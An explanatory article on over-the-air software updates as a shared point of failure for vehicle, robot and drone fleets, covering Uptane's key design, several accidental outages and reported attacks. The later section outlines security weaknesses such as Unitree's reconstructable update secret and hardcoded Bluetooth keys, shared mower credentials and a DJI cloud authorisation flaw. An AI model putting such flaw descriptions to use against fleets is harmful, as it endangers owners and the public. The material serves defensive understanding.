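# Fleet-wide software updates as a correlated point of failure for robots, vehicles and drones

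## How software reaches a whole fleet at once

Cars, factory robots and drones increasingly run software that their makers can replace long after the sale. A fleet is a group of machines that run largely the same software and that one organisation manages from one place, such as a city's robotaxis or one company's delivery drones. Many fleets receive new software as over-the-air (OTA) updates, which arrive over a wireless or internet connection, so the machines do not have to go to a workshop. This lets a maker repair thousands of machines with a single update, but a mistake or an intruder can reach all of them the same way.

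A common component is anything that many machines depend on at once, such as a program, an AI model, a cryptographic key, a server or a supplier. The update channel is one, and so is nearly everything sent through it. Vehicle software is large enough that a lot can go wrong in it. Bhattacharjee and Shi (2025) estimate in *Software Updates for Large-Scale Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* that a connected car has 80 to 100 million lines of code and that fully self-driving prototypes could exceed 250 million.

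### One update, from the programmer to the restart

A software change that reaches every vehicle in a fleet can start outside the company that makes the vehicles. Uptane, a standard for securing software updates to ground vehicles, gives the example of an outside supplier that revises the software for the brake control module on all models of an SUV. The module is one of dozens of small computers in a car, called electronic control units (ECUs). Each ECU runs firmware, the low-level software that operates a device's hardware.

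A build system, a set of automated servers, then turns the programmers' source code into an image, the file that the brake module will run. The build system's administrators can alter the image after the programmers have finished, and a colleague who reviews only the source code would not notice the change. Uptane does not cover compromised build systems or malware inside a trusted package, and leaves them to other tools. This is reasonable, but it means that a secure delivery system will also reliably deliver a malicious image.

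Testing comes next. For self-driving vehicles, Bhattacharjee and Shi describe replaying recorded sensor data through the new software, running it through millions of simulated scenarios, and then running it in "shadow mode" on real vehicles without letting it control them. Testers seldom write any of the software the fleet will run, but they decide what passes. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), the United Nations rule on vehicle software updates, requires carmakers to document each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, and confirmation that it passed verification.

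The supplier, the manufacturer, or both then sign the image with a signing key, a secret number used to mark an update as genuine so that machines will accept it. Whoever holds the key arguably has more power than any single programmer, because a car can check that the right key approved a file but not whether the file is any good. Uptane divides signing among several roles so that one stolen key does not expose the whole system.

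Two servers handle distribution in Uptane's design. People mostly control the image repository, which stores the signed files and changes fairly seldom. The other server, the Director, is mostly automated. It works roughly like this:

1. The car sends the Director a signed list of the software it has installed.
2. The Director looks the car up in a private inventory and checks the list against it.
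3. It works out which newer images suit this car and are compatible with one another.
4. It sends back signed instructions naming the images to install.

Whoever controls the Director can therefore choose which software to send to an entire model line or a single car. Uptane is meant to require an attacker to compromise at least two parts of the system to breach it, although the simplest check it permits relies only on the Director's instructions.

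The car then downloads the files, usually through one ECU that fetches them for itself and the others. A package for a self-driving vehicle can be gigabytes in size, so operators often send only the differences between the old and new versions. Someone who controls the network can delay or block an update, but the ECU should reject an altered one in the next step, when it checks that the image suits its hardware, matches the signed description and is no older than the version it would replace.

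Installation has to wait until the vehicle is in a safe state, generally parked and with enough charge. Many systems write the new version to a spare section of storage while the old one keeps running, then switch over at the restart. If the new version fails, the ECU switches back. *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System* (Zastrow, 2021) lists this ability to restore the previous version among the UN requirements, along with enough power to finish the installation and a ban on driving during any installation that would make driving unsafe. After installation, the ECU reports its new version to the Director. The owner can delay an update by keeping the car offline, but hardly any owners can inspect what the software does.

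Bhattacharjee and Shi note that a large fleet can take days or weeks to update because vehicles have to come off the road first, and they advise starting with a small group. If the update has a flaw, every machine carries it once the last one has restarted, and a shared trigger such as a date or a server message can still set it off across the whole fleet at once.

### Four kinds of content, and different checks

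Besides brake firmware, makers and operators send fleets AI model weights, configuration data and live commands. These often go through different checks, so a fleet with excellent protection for one may have very little for another.

Firmware gets the most formal treatment because defects in it can be dangerous. In November 2026, the carmaker Stellantis recalled Ram pickup trucks over a software defect in the anti-lock brakes (Gunn, 2026, *83,000 Ram pickup trucks recalled for after problems with brake software*). The usual safeguards are a signature, a version check and secure boot, which blocks firmware without a valid signature from running at startup.

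Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how an AI model behaves. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers industrial robots, drones and cars, describes update pipelines and data flows that connect a fleet of robots to shared models in the cloud. If a factory's robot arms sort parts with a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and instructions in words into robot movements, new weights could change how every arm grips, or which objects it treats as parts, without any change to the code. Engineers can't read a few billion changed numbers the way they read a code change, so they have to check the update mostly by running the model and seeing what it does. Bhattacharjee and Shi recommend accuracy and confidence thresholds that a model must meet before the vehicle activates it.

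Configuration data tells existing software what to do or where to do it. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) separates executable updates for drones from "data load", meaning configuration files, maps and missions. A new mission file could send a delivery drone to a different place without changing its firmware, so secure boot would not detect the change. Protecting against this requires checking the mission file itself and comparing the drone's reported position with its plan. For road vehicles, by contrast, UN Regulation No. 156 (2021) counts a change of configuration parameters as a software update. A file that falls under a formal update process in a car could therefore reach a drone with much less scrutiny.

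Drones receive live commands, such as "land" or "return to base", over a radio or cellular link. A command has no version number and cannot be rolled back once the machine has obeyed it. Security depends on whether the machine can verify who sent it. Sharifi and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers broke into a drone's Wi-Fi link, which used encryption already known to be weak, and injected their own control commands. The survey also finds that many low-cost drones lack built-in support for secure boot, so their firmware is poorly protected too.

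The four kinds of content also depend on one another. A route planner that expects a new map format may behave unsafely if the car still holds the old map. Bhattacharjee and Shi therefore want code, maps, calibrations, models and driving policies tied to a single release that installs completely or not at all. This seems right as engineering, but it also enlarges the component that the whole fleet shares, because one release now determines almost everything the vehicle does.

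### Why operators want central updates

Companies update a whole fleet at once mainly for speed, since leaving a known fault on the road for months until each car's annual service would be hard to defend. In 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled more than 1,200 vehicles because their software could misjudge stationary objects such as chains and gates, which had led to low-speed collisions. According to Bhattacharjee and Shi, the fix reached the fleet within weeks. It was not a purely remote repair, because Waymo applied the software patch and an accompanying map update at its central garage to keep sensors and software in step. After a separate incident involving a towed truck, Waymo began deploying a patch within days.

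Central updates are also cheaper than workshop visits. Each visit requires labour and takes a vehicle out of service, while writing a patch costs about the same for a hundred vehicles as for a hundred thousand. Bhattacharjee and Shi consider it infeasible to bring hundreds of autonomous vehicles to a dealership for every bug.

The law also pushes carmakers to keep a working update channel to every vehicle they have sold, and to document it well. American carmakers must fix safety defects at their own expense, including defects in software. Some jurisdictions require companies to report critical updates as recalls or get approval first. Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to hold a certificate for their update management system and renew it at least every three years. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guidance page from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, the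 EU applies the regulation from 7 July 2026 to new complete vehicles whose makers change approved characteristics by software after registration.

### Correlated failure

In a correlated failure, many machines fail together because they share a component. This happens more often than it would if the machines failed independently.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 robots and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent (a worn bearing here, a loose cable there), about 100 robots fail each year. The standard deviation is about 10, so the total is between 70 and 130 in nearly every year, and the company can stock spare parts accordingly. The chance of losing all 10,000 in one year is 0.01^10,000, or 1 in 10^20,000.

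Now suppose one common component causes every failure and has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. Each robot's risk is still 1%, and the average loss is still 100 robots a year. But the company loses no robots in 99 years out of 100, and loses its whole fleet in the other.

Most real fleets presumably fall in between. The middle row of the table shows a hypothetical fleet in which a tenth of each robot's risk comes from the shared component and the rest from independent causes.

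| Source of the failures | Average yearly loss | A typical year | Yearly chance of losing all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent causes only | 100 | 70 to 130 | 1 in 10^20,000 |
| One tenth shared, the rest independent | about 100 | 60 to 120 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| One common component only | 100 | 0 | 1 in 100 |

In a typical year, the middle fleet looks almost the same as the independent one, but its chance of total loss is about one in a thousand instead of zero, almost entirely because of the shared tenth. A good record is also weak evidence of safety. A fleet that depends entirely on one component has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a failure, which would make it look far safer than a fleet that loses 100 robots every year.

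### Stopping a fleet and redirecting it

So far "failure" has meant stopping a fleet, so that its machines no longer work. Redirecting a fleet means making it serve someone else's purpose, which is usually much harder. Uptane ranks attackers' goals by severity, with taking control of a vehicle's ECUs above making them fail.

Redirecting a car is harder than stopping it because more has to go right. A corrupted file can stop a car, and so can a set of software images that are each valid but do not work together. To redirect the car, an intruder needs software that still senses, steers and brakes properly on every hardware version in the fleet. A bug in the intruder's code may well stop the car instead. Redirecting a single vehicle is possible, since researchers once took control of a Jeep Cherokee's steering and braking through its infotainment system.

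In a 2025 test in Oslo, the transport operator Ruter took two electric buses into a mountain, where they were cut off from outside signals, and examined what their manufacturers could access. *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* (2025), published by EMTA, an association of European transport authorities, gives the results. The Dutch bus, made by VDL, had no independent over-the-air (OTA) updates. The Chinese bus, made by Yutong, did, and Yutong could access its battery and power management system over the mobile network. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. Ruter did not report that anyone could drive it remotely.

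Yutong replied that nobody can manipulate steering, braking or acceleration through the software connections, EVMagz reported. That reply addresses redirecting a bus, whereas Ruter's finding was about stopping one. Yutong also called the findings "technically impossible", according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, but a British government inquiry agreed with Ruter on the technical point, though it found no evidence of sabotage. Exposure also depends on how an operator runs its buses. England has about 600 Yutong buses, which receive their updates in garages, not remotely, according to a British government letter summarised by Beyond the Vote (2026).

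Ruter's experts compared the functions of current buses to those of a 2016 car and expect the risk to grow with driver assistance and autonomy, because an autonomous machine already has the working control system that someone trying to redirect it would otherwise have to build. If a drone can fly itself to any coordinates, redirecting it only requires changing the coordinates, which it receives as configuration data.

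## Fleet failures caused by accident

The largest recent fleet failure hit ordinary computers, not vehicles or robots. CrowdStrike, the company responsible, explained how a faulty file got through several rounds of testing. Stellantis, Baidu and Waymo have given much less detail about their own vehicles' failures.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The American security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of an intrusion. The common component was Channel File 291, a configuration file that the company sent to Windows computers running Falcon. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) distinguishes new versions of the program, which contain code, from small files of matching rules that the company sends out between versions. The rules tell the existing program which patterns of behaviour to look for.

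A version of CrowdStrike's Falcon software released in February 2024 could handle a new type of rule, meant to catch attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to pass messages to one another. The definition of this type listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for five months because every rule of this type accepted any value for the 21st input. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a specific value for that input. When the program tried to read the missing input, it read memory past the end of the list of inputs. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error like this crashes the whole computer.

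CrowdStrike had tested the new rule type fairly thoroughly. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st position, and the stress test used a rule written to match any value. Before the two new rules were released, a separate tool, the Content Validator, checked them against the definition, which listed 21 inputs, rather than the program, which supplied 20. Earlier rules had worked without trouble on customers' computers, which presumably made the new ones look routine.

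The checks were therefore less independent than they seemed. Several tests that share one wrong assumption are little better than a single test, so safeguards can fail together just as machines can. Loading the new rules on a few ordinary Windows computers would very probably have exposed the fault, because computers crashed the next time Windows reported a message of the relevant kind. CrowdStrike now tests every new rule before release.

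CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, to a few machines before the rest. It did not stage its rule files, because attackers change their methods quickly and a delayed rule leaves machines unprotected in the meantime. Treating configuration as less risky than code makes sense if a bad file can only make the program look for the wrong things. But this program read the file inside the kernel without checking the length of its own list, so a bad data file could do as much damage as bad code. Drone operators who guard firmware more closely than mission files take a similar risk. CrowdStrike has since added the missing check, begun to stage the rule files, and let customers choose when and where to install them.

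About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, although the file was live for only 78 minutes. That is an average of roughly 109,000 computers a minute, far too fast for anyone to notice the first crashes, find the cause and save most of the rest.

Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed. Falcon's driver loads early in startup, so many machines crashed again before they could download the corrected file, and technicians had to delete the bad one by hand. By 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of Windows machines connected to CrowdStrike was back to about 99% of its earlier level. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was nearly complete.

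Most of the computers that escaped did so by luck. Machines that were switched off or offline for those 78 minutes never received the file. Macs, Linux machines and Windows computers running a version of Falcon older than February's also escaped. A cautious customer who stayed a few months behind the latest version would still have had the flawed code.

### Jeep Wrangler 4xe, October 2025

In October 2025, some Jeep Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids from the 2023 to 2025 model years could lose drive power on the road because of a faulty over-the-air update from FCA US, the American arm of Stellantis. The update was to software the vehicles shared, which ran the telematics box module that provides their mobile connection. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), which the company filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, traces the problem to incomplete communication between this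 module and the hybrid control processor. This could make the processor reset, and if that happened while the vehicle was moving, the driver could lose power without warning.

A connectivity part can interrupt drive power because it exchanges messages with the parts that drive the vehicle. A plug-in hybrid needs a controller to coordinate its engine and electric motor, and while that controller restarts, neither may receive commands to deliver power. The recall report leaves the cause blank, so the exact fault is uncertain. One plausible explanation is that the controller received a message it could not handle and restarted as a safeguard, as many controllers do.

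The telematics module may well have kept working properly, in which case testing it alone would have found no fault. A carmaker that decides how carefully to test an update based on the updated part's function would probably have rated this one low-risk. It is safer to base that decision on which other parts receive messages from the updated part.

The recall covered 24,238 vehicles in the United States, and FCA US estimated that all of them had the defect. When the company decided on the recall, it knew of 111 customer assistance records, 69 field reports and 55 other service records across all its markets, and the regulator had more than 200 complaints. Even if none of these overlapped, they would amount to less than 2% of the number of recalled vehicles. FCA US knew of no crashes or injuries.

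The dates in the recall report run as follows:

- 10 October: the first customer and field reports reach the company.
- 14 October: FCA US opens an investigation. The same day, the American regulator calls about its complaints and Canada's transport department emails about seven more. Both have also seen the problem discussed in online forums.
- 16 October: the company concludes that the vehicles have a safety defect.
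- 17 October: it files the recall report, by which time it has put a temporary fix in place.

Halting the failure therefore took up to a week from the first complaint. The company's temporary fix was to change its "backend policy", apparently a set of rules on its own servers, so owners did not have to visit a workshop immediately. This also means that a setting on a company server could affect, at least indirectly, whether these Jeeps kept moving.

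On 22 October the regulator's letter, NHTSA's *Loss of Drive Power from Over-The-Air Software Update* (2025), noted that a permanent repair was still in development and told the company to amend its report once it had one. Owners were due to get their letters starting on 25 November.

Similar Jeeps were unaffected because they either were not plug-in hybrids or were not in that software release. FCA US did not explain why it left the second group out, so it is hard to tell whether it was rolling the update out cautiously or had not reached them yet.

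### Apollo Go in Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, began to stop in the middle of roads in Wuhan, some of them on elevated expressways. Wuhan was Apollo Go's largest fully driverless operation in China. Police started receiving reports at 8:57 pm and early the next day attributed the stoppages to a suspected system failure, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

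Nobody has officially identified the common component. The leading explanation is that the cars lost their link to Baidu's servers. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) quotes Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, who thought this more likely than a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese article published a hundred days after the outage, states as fact, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with the cloud and that a safety rule then made them stop where they were. An automated message in one passenger's car also gave a "network issue" as the cause.

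This fits the evidence reasonably well, but it doesn't explain what broke the connection. None of these accounts attributes the failure to a software update. A Wuhan transport official said on 2 April that the authorities would publish their findings, but Baidu had not disclosed the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). When Baidu (2026) announced its second-quarter results in August, it claimed "an outstanding safety record" in its summary of the robotaxi business and did not mention the outage there.

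At least 100 cars stopped, according to a traffic police officer whom Reuters cited in a story carried by The Express Tribune (2026). An AI-generated summary on Caixin Global's page puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars as of late 2024. If that is about right, roughly a tenth of the fleet stopped in traffic, which is surprisingly few if every car lost the same server at once. The fault may have affected only part of the system, or many of the other cars may have been parked, so nobody noticed that they had failed too.

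Neither Baidu nor the police have said when the cars could move again. One passenger, Lu Guanggu, told Wang's outlet that a trip that should have taken about 20 minutes took nearly two hours, after the car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of passing traffic. Videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis, although the police reported no injuries.

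Stopping is often the right response when a single car has a fault. After the outage, Chinese media pointed out that dozens of cars stopping at once are a hazard to the whole city's traffic, as 김 (2026) reports in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가*. Testing one car at a time would not reveal this hazard. A draft mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June, requires a car to handle a lost connection safely by itself.

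Recovery took months, mostly because of regulation rather than repairs. Baidu suspended the Wuhan service on 1 April. FintecDaily reported that passengers in some outer districts could hail cars again in early August, but that in one of those districts they waited a long time and no car accepted the order. *BIDU (Trans)* (DolphinResearch, 2026), a set of notes on Baidu's August call with investors, mentions a "systematic review" to make the system more robust, but no specific repair.

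In April, three national agencies in China called in officials from cities with robotaxis, told local governments to conduct their own safety reviews, and stopped issuing new permits (The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026). The review ended in late June, and permits then gradually resumed in some cities (The Star, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*, 2026).

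Reports of stalled cars came only from Wuhan, although Apollo Go operated in more than a dozen cities, so the fault was probably local. Two competitors with their own systems, Pony AI and WeRide, said their services were running normally. But the government's permit freeze also stopped them from adding cars or entering new cities.

### Waymo in San Francisco, December 2025

*China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) suggests that the closest parallel to the Wuhan incident is the failure of Waymo's cars during a power cut in San Francisco three months earlier. No update caused that failure, and the cars did roughly what their designers intended. The cars shared a rule in their driving software and the remote staff it relied on.

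Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the rule usually worked. But requests for confirmation came in faster than people could answer them, and some cars sat waiting at junctions.

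Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco's coverage of a March 2026 city hearing. Suppose each check takes one minute, so the assistants can clear 70 requests a minute. At 60 requests a minute, hardly anyone waits. At 80, the backlog grows by ten every minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are in the queue and a new request takes more than four minutes to answer. These rates are invented, but they show how the service could cope in the afternoon and become overwhelmed in the evening without any change to the software. There were enough staff while the cars needed help at different times, but the power cut made them all need it at once.

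Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. A company spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered that area between noon and 11 pm, so there were about two stoppages per car on average. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of the hearing, but that figure seems to be the number of stoppages, not cars.

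Waymo took more than four hours to halt its service. The power failed at about 1:09 pm, and the company paused the service that evening, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. At 5:46 pm Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, and more texts followed over the next three hours, as described in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo told the hearing that it had delayed the pause so that passengers could reach their destinations. The electricity company's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic.

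The overload also affected Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. City staff called it 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. A Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

After Waymo paused the service, it directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if the system handles each car separately. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon, about a day after the power failed.

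Cars outside the blackout avoided the problem mainly because they met no dark traffic signals. Waymo responded with an update that gives every car information about regional power cuts and lets it cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue for human help, but if the new rule is wrong for some kind of junction, every car will make the same mistake there.

### Speed and recovery compared

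| Failure | Machines affected | Time until halted | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | About 8.5 million computers | 78 minutes | About 99% back online by the tenth day |
| Jeep Wrangler 4xe | 24,238 recalled vehicles | Up to a week after the first complaint | No permanent fix on 22 October, 12 days after the first complaint |
| Apollo Go, Wuhan | At least 100 robotaxis | Service suspended the next day | Partial service after four months |
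| Waymo, San Francisco | Just over 800 robotaxis in the affected area | More than four hours | Service resumed the next afternoon |

Only the CrowdStrike case gives a good measure of how fast an update can spread a fault. A vehicle fleet would probably fail more slowly, because parked cars are harder to reach than computers that are always on and online. But the Jeep recall suggests that a carmaker may also take days to notice an intermittent fault, because the first complaints are scattered.

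Recovery seems to depend mainly on whether the machines can still receive instructions. The Jeeps stayed connected, so FCA US could stop the power losses remotely within days. The crashed Windows computers could not stay running long enough to download a correction, so people had to fix them in person. If the Wuhan cars did lose their connection, Baidu could not have fixed them remotely either, and its cars were stopped in traffic with people inside. An operator that plans to repair its fleet remotely also needs a plan for faults that break the remote link.

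Four failures that made the news can't show how often fleets fail, since successful updates go unreported. The two robotaxi cases also suggest that handling updates carefully would leave much of the risk in place. A power cut and too few people to answer the cars' requests for help were enough to cause the San Francisco failure, and a lost connection alone may have caused the one in Wuhan.

All four cases stopped machines, and none gave anyone control of a fleet. Accidents would hardly ever do that, so even a long record of them would be weak evidence that a deliberate attacker is unlikely to redirect a fleet. The cases do show that a bad file can pass its maker's checks and reach millions of machines before anyone withdraws it. An attacker who could get a file signed would be using the same route.

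## Attacks on the update channel and the signatures that protect it

An attacker can usually compromise a fleet faster by taking over something all its machines depend on than by breaking into them one at a time. The attacker could steal the signing key, break into the server that distributes updates and commands, extract a secret that every unit shares, or exploit a cloud service that fails to check who owns which device. An attack in 2022 disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems at once, and since 2025 researchers have found similar vulnerabilities in walking robots, lawnmowers and vacuum cleaners. Nobody redirected a fleet of vehicles or robots in any of these cases.

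### What a digital signature does

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The maker keeps the signing key secret and puts the matching public key in every machine. The public key can check signatures but can't produce them, so someone who extracts it from a car they have bought can do no harm with it.

To sign an update, the maker runs the file through a hash function to get a short fingerprint, usually 256 bits long. Changing one bit of the file produces a different fingerprint. The maker combines the fingerprint with the signing key to produce the signature, and sends it with the file. The machine computes the fingerprint of the file it receives and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.

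RSA is one of the oldest signature schemes and still a common one. With numbers small enough to do by hand, it works like this:

1. The maker picks two secret prime numbers, 3 and 11. It publishes their product, 33, and a public exponent, 3.
2. It uses the primes to find the signing key. This has to be a number that, multiplied by the public exponent, leaves a remainder of 1 after division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. The number 7 works, because 3 × 7 = 21.
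3. To sign an update whose fingerprint is 4, the maker raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.
4. A car raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the same as the fingerprint, so the car accepts the update.

Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can calculate the 7 in the same way and sign updates. Real keys use much larger numbers (a 2048-bit one has 617 digits) and are safe only as long as nobody can factor those numbers. Real systems also add fixed formatting, called padding, to the fingerprint before signing it, which blocks several kinds of forgery.

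Some products instead protect their updates with a single secret shared by the maker and the machine. This is simpler and faster, but each machine then contains the secret needed to forge an update.

### Four ways to reach many machines

A thief with the signing key can make a malicious file that every machine will accept as genuine. The thief still has to deliver the file, so a stolen key is most dangerous when the thief also has access to a distribution server.

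According to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an advisory from a group of security researchers in Austin, Texas, the Chinese robot maker Unitree protects its update packages with a single-secret scheme and leaves the information needed to reconstruct the secret in the robots' own update software. An attacker can therefore forge a package that a robot can't tell from Unitree's own, without having to steal anything. The forged package could overwrite the robot's whole operating system, and could permanently destroy the robot or hide new functions in it that survive later updates.

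The flaw appears to affect everything Unitree was selling on 26 February 2026, according to *CVE-2026-1442 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the US government's public database of software flaws. At that time, no publicly documented method could install a forged update package on a robot without its owner's knowledge. Someone with physical access to a robot could alter it, but reaching a whole fleet would require a second flaw in how Unitree delivers updates. The database entry does not independently confirm the finding, because its description matches the advisory almost word for word and the government had not added its own severity score. AHA! also did not notify Unitree before publishing, citing past hostility to such reports, so the company had no chance to dispute the finding or fix the flaw first.

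An attacker who controls a distribution server can use its existing connections to reach every machine. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. By Viasat's account, they got in through a misconfigured remote-access device and moved to the part of the network used to manage the modems. They then sent management commands to a large number of modems at once, overwriting essential data in the modems' memory. Viasat had to ship nearly 30,000 replacements. The American, British and EU authorities blamed Russia.

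Viasat described the commands as legitimate, so the attackers apparently did not need to forge anything. Live commands are harder to protect than updates because a server must be able to issue them at any moment, and anyone who breaks into the server can use its authority to do the same. The German company Enercon also lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines, but the turbines kept generating power because they could run without it.

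If all units share the same secret, an attacker who extracts it from one robot can use it against the others. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth link that owners use to set up Wi-Fi on several models of Unitree's four-legged and humanoid robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* explains that the link relied on keys that were built into the firmware and that Makris had published that July. Anyone within radio range could use them to take complete control of a robot. An infected robot could then find and infect others nearby without further help from the attacker.

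If each infected robot in a warehouse infected one more every minute, one infection could grow to 1,000 in about ten minutes. This is mainly a danger where an owner keeps many robots together. The infection would not spread easily across a town, because Bluetooth usually reaches only tens of metres and few streets have many robots.

Makris and Finisterre published a demonstration that only reboots a robot. Makris warned that an attacker could also stop a robot from installing new firmware, which would block the update meant to repair it. The two first contacted Unitree in May. On 29 September the company announced that it had finished most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

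Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found a similar mistake in Hookii's robot lawnmowers. Every mower used the same credentials to connect to the company's message server. These credentials and a further lapse on the server let the researchers list 267 connected mowers and send commands to any of them. Giving each mower its own credentials would limit the damage if someone dismantled one and extracted them, but the factory would have to keep more records. The researchers also found that a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot had unsigned firmware.

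An AI tool did much of the work in that study under human supervision, and the researchers estimate that it made their assessments three to five times faster. Their evidence for this is fairly loose, and most of them work for the company behind the tool. They write in the paper's abstract that finding these flaws would once have taken months, but the one human-led assessment they describe took about five hours and had similar results. Even so, an attacker who could do five hours of work much faster could try many more products.

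A cloud service can expose a fleet even when the machines' firmware has no flaw. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, February 2026) describes how Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, tried to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a games controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the token that identified him as its owner. The servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch live video, switch on microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes. He reported the flaw to the technology site The Verge and did not exploit it.

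The servers apparently checked that the token was genuine but not which vacuums it covered, so any genuine token would work on all of them. Firmware signatures don't prevent this kind of attack because the intruder sends no firmware, and the machines receive ordinary requests from their maker's own server.

The Viasat attackers disabled the fleet they targeted. The researchers who examined the Unitree robots and the Hookii mowers showed that they could take control of machines, but did not use a fleet for their own ends. Azdoufal probably came closest, since a vacuum that films its owner's home for a stranger is being used for the stranger's ends, but he was not trying to spy on anyone.

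Criminals have hijacked fleets of simpler devices for years. In 2016 the Mirai malware used factory-set passwords to take over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers, and its operators used the devices' internet connections to flood websites with traffic. Redirecting a walking robot takes more than an internet connection, but Unitree's robots already come with the software that makes them walk. The lack of a similar case with robots so far is probably due more to their small numbers and the good intentions of the people who found these flaws than to any technical barrier.

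### How Uptane divides the keys

Uptane's designers assumed that attackers would sooner or later steal some keys or break into a server, so they divided the keys. The image repository, which stores the signed files, and the Director, which decides what each car should install, each have their own set of four signing roles:

- Root lists the public keys of the other three roles and can replace any that someone steals.
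- Targets signs a description of each image, including its fingerprint, its length, the hardware it suits and its release number.
- Snapshot signs a list of the current versions of those descriptions, so that nobody can mix old ones with new ones.
- Timestamp signs a short-lived notice of the latest list, so that a car can tell if someone is hiding newer releases from it.

The most powerful keys are offline, on devices with no network connection, and a person has to fetch them to sign anything. For the image repository, these are the Root and Targets keys. The Director generates separate instructions for each car, too many for people to sign by hand, so only its Root key can stay offline.

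A role can also require several signatures. If Root has five keys and any three must sign, a thief has to steal three of them, and the company can lose two without locking itself out. If each key had an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of at least three being stolen would be about 1 in 100,000. But if all five are kept in the same safe, one theft can take them all, and the chance goes back up to 1%.

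When a car looks for updates, the full check runs as follows:

1. The car gets the current time from a source it can verify, so that it can reject files that have expired.
2. It downloads the Director's signed files and checks Root, Timestamp, Snapshot and Targets in that order. It rejects any file that has too few valid signatures, has expired, or has a lower version number than the one it already holds.
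3. If the Director has listed new images, the car puts the image repository's files through the same checks.
4. It compares the two descriptions of each image, which have to agree.
5. It downloads the images and checks them against the descriptions. Each ECU, the small computer that will run the image, refuses one with a lower release number than its present software.

The release numbers protect against replay, in which an attacker sends out an old but genuine update to bring back a flaw that the maker has since fixed. Checking the signature would not detect this attack, because the signature on an old update stays valid. The release numbers also make it harder to undo a bad update. A car can return to its spare copy of the previous version if an installation fails, but a maker that discovers a fault a week later generally has to send out the old software again under a new number.

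Some small ECUs don't have the memory or computing power for the full check. Uptane lets them check only the Director's signed list, while the car's main update unit does the rest. A carmaker can also allow a supplier to sign images for that supplier's own ECUs and no others. What an attacker gains depends on the combination:

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| The network, but no keys | Delay or block updates |
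| The Director's online keys | Withhold updates, or install genuine images that do not work together |
| The Director's online keys and one car's main update unit | Install malware on the small ECUs in that car that check only the Director's list |
| The image repository's Targets, Snapshot and Timestamp keys | Add malware to the repository, but not make cars install it unless the Director lists it |
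| One supplier's key, the image repository's Snapshot and Timestamp keys, and the Director's online keys | Install malware on that supplier's ECUs across the fleet |
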